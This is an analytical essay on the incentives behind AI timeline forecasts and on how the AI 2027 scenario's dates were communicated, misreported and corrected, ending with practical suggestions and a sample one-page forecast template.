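The evidence from economics doesn't settle whether caution or exaggeration is more common. Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model to 1,318 forecasts of American growth that *Business Week* published for the years 1972 to 2004. They estimated that honest forecasters would have given their private evidence a weight of 0.13, given how noisy it was. The actual forecasters gave it 0.27, about twice as much. On the same estimates, forecasters trying only to win a contest would have given it about 0.32, so the actual forecasters behaved much more like contestants than like people protecting a reputation.

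But overconfident forecasters also give their private evidence too much weight, because they sincerely think it is better than it is. Readers can't tell from the published numbers whether a forecaster misjudged the evidence or strategically exaggerated it.

Anonymous surveys might separate the two motives, because forecasters can't gain fame from them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters keeps participants' names off their forecasts. Its organisers thought this would let people take extreme positions without feeling pressure to conform. Marinovic and colleagues found that its forecasts were more spread out than those in a survey that named the forecasters. This is consistent with names making people cautious, whereas the *Business Week* estimates suggest the opposite. However, many forecasters apparently send the anonymous survey the same numbers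 they have already prepared for publication, so the comparison may be weak evidence about either motive.

Studies of stock analysts are just as mixed. Two that Marinovic and colleagues review found that analysts exaggerated their private evidence, while another found signs of herding in buy and sell recommendations. Seniority may explain some of the disagreement. The economist Owen Lamont found that older and more established forecasters made more extreme and less accurate forecasts, which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that junior analysts risk more by being bold.

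AI forecasters may have an incentive to exaggerate because bold dates attract attention and people forget the wrong ones. When a date passes, the forecaster can also say that the milestone has been reached under a weaker definition, or that they had meant something more demanding. The economists' surveys also rewarded success more than they punished failure. Laster and colleagues note that magazines profiled the previous year's best forecaster but had good reason not to embarrass the worst, since firms took part voluntarily.

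Nobody has measured how much a failed AI prediction harms the person who made it. Some records of failures now exist, such as AI Forecast Ledger's, but they do forecasters little harm if employers and journalists don't consult them. A successful prediction can certainly help a forecaster. Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years up to 2026 held up well, and he has described *AI 2027* as partly a result of that success.

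Forecasters who want attention and those who want to avoid blame both have reasons not to publish explicit forecasts. A page of ranges makes a date less striking, and each checkable statement is another chance to be blamed for a mistake. So company leaders and commentators can constantly name near dates, yet very few people publish the numbers behind them.

### Which incentive applies to whom

The table combines the little that people have observed about AI forecasters with evidence from other fields.

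| Group | Likely effect on their forecasts | Evidence about AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior academics | Close to colleagues' views, or no date at all | None | Hong and colleagues on junior analysts |
| Senior academics | More freedom to stand out | None | Lamont on established economists |
| Company leaders raising money | Early dates with loose definitions | Todd found them mostly too optimistic | Hong and Kubik on optimistic analysts |
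| Company staff with secret information | Silence or vague hints | Anthropic's redactions to METR's report | The theory of reputation |
| Advocates | Whichever dates help the cause | None | Mixed findings on economists' employers |
| Independent forecasters | Unusual dates, early or late | A few examples | Laster and colleagues on independent firms |

**Academics.** A university researcher's career depends on the judgement of peers, so the nearest comparison is the research on junior analysts. The comparison is loose because analysts have to forecast, whereas most AI researchers at universities aren't employed to. A researcher who never names a date loses nothing professionally. Researchers are therefore more likely to stay silent than to shade a forecast, and silence leaves no record to study.

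**Company leaders.** *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that accurate stock analysts were more likely to move to prestigious firms, but that among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones did better. When an analyst's firm was helping to sell shares in a company the analyst covered, accuracy mattered less to the analyst's career and optimism mattered more. The head of an AI company who is raising money has an even more direct interest in optimism, because investors are putting in money based on the future the forecast describes.

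Their forecasts still have some value because they also have inside information. The incentive could explain Todd's finding that leaders were mostly too optimistic, but so could sincere enthusiasm, because people who expect AI to take decades are less likely to found AI companies.

Employees of AI companies often have the best evidence about the next year but are the least free to use it in public forecasts. Even a date given without explanation can reveal inside information. Suppose the public estimate is 2032 and an employee announces 2029. Readers who assume the employee gave equal weight to public and inside evidence can infer that the inside evidence pointed to 2026. A vague answer protects both the company's information and the employee's reputation, so outsiders can't tell which motive produced it.

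Commercial secrecy explains Anthropic's redactions to METR's report, whereas concern for reputation would not. This is one of the few cases with direct evidence from AI.

Advocates who campaign for urgent action gain from predicting an early date but lose credibility if that date passes without the predicted event. They may prefer wording such as "could arrive as soon as 2027", which sounds urgent without giving a probability. Advocates who want governments to concentrate on present harms gain from a later date. Studies of economists give mixed support for the idea that forecasters' interests bias their forecasts. According to Laster and colleagues, Takatoshi Ito found that exchange rate forecasters leaned towards outcomes that would benefit their employers. In their own data on economic growth, Laster and colleagues found no such bias for most types of firm, though few of those firms had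 an obvious stake in one answer.

Critics can influence readers' expectations without giving a forecast. Someone who repeatedly attacks predictions of AGI in 2050 as absurdly late, but ignores predictions of 2027, leaves the impression that they expect AGI soon. They can then claim to have been right if it arrives early, or point out that they never named a date if it doesn't. It is reasonable to show that a model is broken without offering a replacement, as titotal did, but it is not reasonable for a critic to later claim credit for a forecast they never made.

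Independent forecasters have the most to gain from publicity and the fewest bosses to upset, so the contest model fits them best. The AI Futures Project's early dates match that model's predictions. However, a group interested only in attention would probably not have published its parameters, paid a critic for finding mistakes and graded its own failures. The group may benefit from a reputation for openness, or its members may care about being right. The economic models leave out the desire to be right, except where someone pays for accuracy.

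### Costs that have nothing to do with reputation

Even a forecaster who doesn't fear embarrassment may avoid explicit near-term forecasts because they take a long time to make and few people are paid to make them. According to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, forecasting platforms generally pay little or nothing, so most people forecast as a hobby. As they advance in their main careers, an evening of forecasting costs them more in lost income, and many stop. Forecasting projects also often end when the person running them moves on.

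Tournaments also leave forecasters little time for each question, because organisers need many questions to tell skill from luck. In one Forecasting Research Institute project on the risk of human extinction from AI, participants spent an average of 55 hours on 38 questions, or less than an hour and a half on each. Kwa's deliberately simple model took about ten times that long, and METR needed about 27 person-weeks to assess the acceleration at one company. People forecasting in their spare time can't do that kind of work.

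Forecasters also have little incentive to explain their reasoning. A scoring rule rewards the final probability, so a forecast from a careful model can get the same score as a hunch. In a competition, explaining a good argument helps rivals, so some scoring rules discourage it. Organisers can reduce this problem by scoring teams instead of individuals.

Feedback is also slow. A weather forecaster can learn from hundreds of forecasts a year, while someone forecasting AI two years ahead may complete only a few cycles before the methods and the technology have changed. Habits that work for ordinary questions can also fail badly in AI forecasting. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a large catastrophe each year. Someone who says 2% every year is right, but until a catastrophe happens, someone who says 0% has the better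 score. There is a 67% chance that no catastrophe will happen within 20 years, so the person who says 0% could keep the better score for much of a career.

Some AI milestones could also make the prize for predicting them worthless. If AI brings enormous wealth, the winnings will hardly matter, and if AI kills everyone, nobody will collect them. A forecaster who cares about winnings therefore has a reason to bet against these outcomes even if they think one is likely. This affects forecasts of superintelligence much more than forecasts of how much AI will help programmers next year.

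Some people keep quiet because they fear that a credible early date would encourage companies and governments to race. The fear has some basis. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes a February 2023 tweet in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent campaigner against building superintelligence, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. That was one person's opinion, and it concerned years of writing about AGI in general. The leading companies now have better information than outside forecasters and are already spending as if AGI were near, so they probably learn little from another public date. It could still influence a government that has not yet decided how seriously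 to take AGI.

Others doubt that more precise dates would change what anyone does. AI forecasting questions have often not been tied to a particular decision. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions a Metaculus question about the number of language-processing papers researchers would post online by 2030, and suggests asking instead whether particular safety research would succeed. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that the danger is already close enough to justify action, that a good plan should work for a wide range of dates, and that changing plans whenever a forecast moves wastes effort.

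How far this is true depends on the decision. Suppose someone can choose between two projects. The slow one is worth 10 if AI has not automated research before 2029 and nothing otherwise, while the quick one is worth 4 whatever happens. The slow project is better as long as the chance of automation before 2029 is below 60%. Raising the forecast from 30% to 45% therefore leaves the choice unchanged, but raising it from 55% to 65% makes the quick project better. Someone who treats the median as a deadline would drop the slow project at 50%, when it is still worth 5 on average. They need the probability of automation before 2029, which a median alone or the word "soon" would not give them.

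## Publishing a forecast so that it is understood and can be corrected

Readers may remember a single year from a forecast even when the forecaster publishes every probability. *AI 2027* is the best-documented case because so many people read it. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance also read it.

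### How people read *AI 2027*

The team disclosed in a footnote on the first page that it expected events to take longer than in the story. Astral Codex Ten subtitled its launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and in it Scott Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had about a 20% chance of moving at least that quickly. But the title included the year 2027, and Kokotajlo's median wasn't on the front page. The team kept 2027 partly because moving the story back a year would have been tedious.

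In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that his timelines were now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as a retraction. He told readers they could rest more easily and that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. But Kokotajlo had not ruled out AGI in Trump's second term, and two months later he still gave a 28% chance that TED-AI would arrive before the term ended.

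The team added its note about modes and medians to the scenario's front page that same month, but this didn't prevent a second round of confusion in January, after the release of the AI Futures Model. A Guardian article, republished in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, contrasted superintelligence in 2027 with a "new horizon" of 2034. The 2027 date came from the scenario, which followed the team's most likely year. The 2034 date came from the new model with Lifland's median settings, which the website displayed by default. Like-for-like comparisons show much smaller changes.

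| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press's: the story's date for superintelligence, then the model's with Lifland's settings | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

Other outlets made worse errors. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article from Inc, reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The scenario has two endings, and AI kills nearly everyone in only one of them, in 2030.

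The AI Futures Project published a correction that named the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. It objected to coverage that implied the team had been confident about 2027, compared an old mode with a new median or model output, or presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The website had labelled the settings as Lifland's next to the results, but the team still switched the default to Kokotajlo's because he is better known and journalists were going to attribute the number to him.

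The journalists had some excuse. The AI Futures Project conceded in its correction that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". Near the top of its December post announcing the new model, it had also said that the new model predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. This compared the outputs of two models, neither of which was anyone's final forecast, and a reporter in a hurry could easily miss that.

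Better labelling may not have been enough. The Guardian's article mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and it quoted Kokotajlo saying that their timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start. The headline still described him as delaying his timeline.

Corrections also spread slowly. In October 2026, nine months after this correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The report got the statistic, the milestone and the person wrong, and it was out of date, because Kokotajlo had by then moved his forecasts earlier twice.

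### What a detailed story gives up

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026, Lifland said that people had focused on the scenario's date more than the team expected, and he thought the title was one reason. He was still fairly pleased, because many readers had come to take the possibility of fast progress seriously. He was mainly disappointed that so few people had built on the scenario or written good alternatives.

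He described a trade-off between detail and plausibility. A vague claim is more likely to be true, but readers can't do much with it. A detailed story helps people notice problems and say where they disagree, even though nearly every detail will probably be wrong. For instance, the team had to pick specific goals for its fictional AI, and Lifland recalled giving that choice perhaps a 10–20% chance of being right.

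Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future either. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening. The best guess for any given month is that nothing very strange happens, but over two years there is a 52% chance of at least one such event. He thought the team had probably included too few of these events.

The same arithmetic affects the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance of slowing AI down. None is likely enough to go into the story, but if they are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one does slow AI down. A scenario that leaves out every delay that is unlikely on its own will tend to place events too early, so its title is a poor place for a date, which readers will take as the forecast.

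The team's next scenario, from July 2026, also has a year in its name. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes governments delaying superintelligence until 2040, but this time the AI Futures Project called it "a recommendation, not a prediction" at the start of its announcement. Axios correctly reported it as a proposal. This is only one article, and the team had shared the scenario in advance, but it suggests that a plain statement near the title works better than a footnote.

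### Whether to publish an imperfect model

titotal objected most to "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". In physics, titotal argued, people rely on a model only if it has a strong conceptual justification or has matched real data, and the *AI 2027* models had neither. It would be better to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Marcus's version was blunter. He called the scenario "a work of fiction" and thought that such stories served as marketing for the AI companies.

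Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that theirs was the "least bad" timeline model available. Publishing it showed where their estimates came from and gave others something to improve. Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points, but told AXRP that he disagreed with basically all the arguments against this sort of work. Someone who rejects every model still has to make decisions, and will base them on expectations about AI that nobody else can inspect.

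In response to the critique, one of titotal's admirers put forward a third view, that a flawed model can be good enough to act on, since doing nothing is itself a bet that life will stay roughly normal. The writer considered decisions such as saving less for retirement, putting off having children and leaving a computer science degree to work on AI safety to be reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage if AGI came late. That seems right about leaving the degree, but less so about putting off children. The writer also doubted that any policy is robust to every timeline, because what a government can do within five years differs so much from what it can do within thirty.

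Later events support part of each view. Readers did trust the forecast more than it deserved, and then discounted it more than the revisions justified. The equations contributed less to this than titotal's argument would suggest, because the press mostly misread a title and a default setting. But the models did give a false impression of where the date came from. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the timeline model, finished later, was mainly an explanation of their reasoning. Many readers assumed that the model had produced the story. Forecasters who use a model to check an intuition should say that the intuition came first.

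Publishing led to corrections. Within weeks, Peter Johnson, a reader, pointed out how little the superexponential curve depended on its starting point. titotal's review followed in June and the rebuilt model in December. Review before publication had been much less effective. Hundreds of people read drafts of the scenario, but according to Lifland, almost none looked at the write-up of the timeline model.

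Kokotajlo and colleagues had also hoped that by "sticking our necks out" they would let people judge years later who was right. That has partly happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* could grade the scenario only because it contained so many figures. It is less clear whether the corrections made the forecast more accurate, since the evidence from Anthropic later moved the dates back.

As Lifland remembered it, Kokotajlo gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 even when his median was latest. People who had prepared for a one-in-five chance therefore had no reason to stop when Marcus announced the postponement, though anyone who had prepared as if AGI were certain to arrive by then had misread the forecast from the beginning. So there is a decent case for acting on a flawed model as long as people act on its probabilities, and a forecaster can make that easier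 by not leading with a date.

### Practices and their limits

The first remedy is to publish the mode, the median and a few percentiles together, and to label each with the forecaster and the milestone. Readers can then see that 2027 and 2028 are two summaries of one forecast. The table in the AI Futures Project's correction gives three summary statistics for several milestones, separately for each person's judgement and each model's output. This detail suits specialists, but a journalist will pick one number from the table, so the forecaster should choose a headline number first.

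Dated versions with permanent links let people quote a forecast exactly and compare it with later ones. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues could link to Kokotajlo's forecast of 16 August and show how little chance he had given to the acceleration that followed. Without such records, Lifland and Kokotajlo had to search old comments and tweets to reconstruct their medians since 2018, and Lifland could not remember exactly why he had made two of his revisions. Including a line or two of reasons with each version would have prevented that.

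Old versions keep circulating, though. After the April 2026 update, the "our latest forecasts" link on the front page of *AI 2027* still led to a version from January. Interviews also go out of date. Listeners to AXRP in August heard Lifland give 2032 as his median for the Automated Coder, when his published median that month was January 2030. The conversation had evidently taken place months earlier. He warned that his timelines might already be shorter and told listeners to check the website.

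**Adjustable inputs** let a sceptic see which assumption matters. On the AI Futures Model's website, anyone can enter their own values and get new dates. Few visitors will, so in practice the forecaster is publishing the default settings. Visitors also can't change the equations, where many of the worst errors were. Lifland would like more people to pick the parameter they consider most wrong and write up why, which would help him more than an unexplained new date.

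A fixed schedule stops forecasters from updating only when the news is dramatic or suits them. After the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues tentatively planned to publish one every quarter. They explained that the next, which they called the "Q2.5" update, was late because they had been finishing *AI 2040* and a post on regulation, and because the changes to the model took time. They published the November update in a hurry after METR's report and warned that it might contain errors. A small group can't keep to a strict calendar and also react to important evidence, so it may be better to promise a short note every quarter, even if only to report "no change", and a full revision when something big happens.

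Paying for error reports gives outsiders a reason to look for mistakes. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the team's mind enough that it would have written the scenario substantially differently. These sums are small for the work involved. titotal wrote the long critique in spare time, and the $500 that followed can't have been the motive. The forecaster also decides what counts as an error, but a public offer makes it awkward to ignore a critic who has found one.

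The same page offers $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. A rival forecast is more useful than a list of faults, because readers can compare two accounts of what happens next. The offer drew little response, though one writer, Yitzi, described a future in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and protests push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. *AI 2027* took more than a year from first draft to publication, with two and later three people working on it full time, and a $2,500 prize won't pay for anything comparable. It would be more realistic to ask for a one-page rival forecast of the same milestones.

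A panel's median forecast shields individual forecasters from blame, but it isn't necessarily accurate. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most, and pooled forecasts seldom come with a rule that readers can check. The team used the panel approach on a smaller scale by publishing estimates from FutureSearch's forecasters next to its own.

Anonymity could help people whose employers would object to them publishing a date, but it hides their track record and their interests. A lasting pseudonym, like titotal's, is a reasonable compromise because readers can see what the person got right over the years without knowing where they work.

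### Bets

The team also asked sceptics to bet. A few weeks after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues had confirmed two bets.

- Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch will judge.
- Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate, as of April 2028, than Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit wins $100 if so and pays $800 if not. The judges will come from a list that includes Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock and the top three AIs of the day.

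The terms of a bet can reveal beliefs that are unclear in prose. The team makes money on average from Kulveit's bet only if the new scenario has more than a one-in-nine chance of matching the old one. In the post announcing the bet, a member of the team called the odds "criminal" and thought the team was giving money away to Kulveit. Basch's even-odds bet suited Kokotajlo, but it was a losing bet by Lifland's own forecast, because his median for a superhuman coder at the time was 2030.

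Most of the other offers were effectively bets on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. Twenty bets on that question test only one prediction, and the team preferred bets on what would happen if there were an explosion. Those bets are more informative, but they are void if no explosion happens.

Larger bets face a different problem because they have to compete with bank loans. A commenter on a link to the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. A believer in short timelines would have no use for winnings after transformative AI, so the sceptic has to pay now, and the believer repays a larger sum later if the world still looks normal. As the commenter recognised, this is close to a loan.

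Suppose the sceptic lends the believer $1,000 for three years. The believer could borrow the same amount from a bank at 10% a year and owe $1,331. If debts won't matter after transformative AI, the bank loan won't matter either, so the believer shouldn't promise the sceptic more than $1,331. The sceptic could instead invest the $1,000 at 5% a year and have $1,158, so the repayment must exceed that by enough to cover the chance that AI arrives and nobody repays. If the sceptic puts that chance at 5%, the minimum acceptable repayment is $1,219 and the two can make a deal. At 15%, the minimum is $1,362, which is more than the believer should promise.

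The believer's probability doesn't affect that price. Someone who is 30% confident faces the same limit as someone who is 90% confident, so the terms of the bet wouldn't show how sure they are. The sceptic also has to trust someone who has been paid in advance and doesn't expect to have to repay the money. Bets on earlier milestones, such as Basch's, avoid most of these problems because money should still be useful when they resolve.

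### A one-page template

The example below is an invented forecast of the Automated Coder. It has two inputs, the number of times AI's contribution to coding still has to double and how long each doubling takes. Both are lognormal and independent, so the median wait is the product of their medians, 4 × 5 = 20 months. The ends of the 80% range are a factor of 2 from the median for the first input and 1.5 for the second. For the product, the factor is

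e^√[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²] ≈ 2.2,

which gives a range of 9 to 45 months. The forecaster then allows a 20% chance that progress stalls, so every cumulative probability before 2040 is 80% of the model's.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Headline | 2028 is the most likely year, but there is a 51% chance that the milestone comes later or never |
| Forecaster and version | A. Example, version 1, 1 January 2027, at a permanent address |
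| Interests | University employee with no shares in AI companies |
| Milestone | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Evidence that counts | AIs complete 95% of the company's coding projects with no person writing or editing code |
| Judges | Two of three named engineers, deciding up to six months after each date |
| Condition | Deliberate delays cost the leading company no more than three months |
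| Mode | 2028 (33%) |
| Percentiles | 10% by October 2027, 25% by March 2028, 50% by January 2029, 75% by May 2031, 90% after 2040 |
| Probability by year | 17% by the end of 2027, 49% by the end of 2028, 66% by the end of 2029 |
| Without the condition | 42% by the end of 2028, from a 25% chance of a slowdown and a 20% chance of the milestone if there is one |
| Input 1: doublings needed | 4 (80% range 2–8), judgement, starting from an uplift of 2 |
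| Input 2: months per doubling | 5 (80% range 3.3–7.5), staff surveys adjusted by judgement |
| Rule | Wait = input 1 × input 2, with a spreadsheet that readers can change |
| Model's output alone | Median September 2028, 80% range October 2027 to September 2030 |
| Adjustment | A 20% chance that progress stalls and the milestone doesn't arrive before 2040 |
| Checkpoint | Expected uplift on 1 July 2027 is 3.3. At 5 or more, the median moves at least six months earlier. At 2.5 or less, it moves at least six months later |
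| Weakest point | Nobody has measured present uplift well |
| Changes since the last version | None, first version |
| Next update | 1 July 2027, or within two weeks of a new independent measurement of uplift |
| Corrections | $100 for an error that moves the median by a month or more, with all corrections listed on the same page |
| Bet on offer | $100 at even odds that the milestone arrives by the end of 2029, void if the condition fails |
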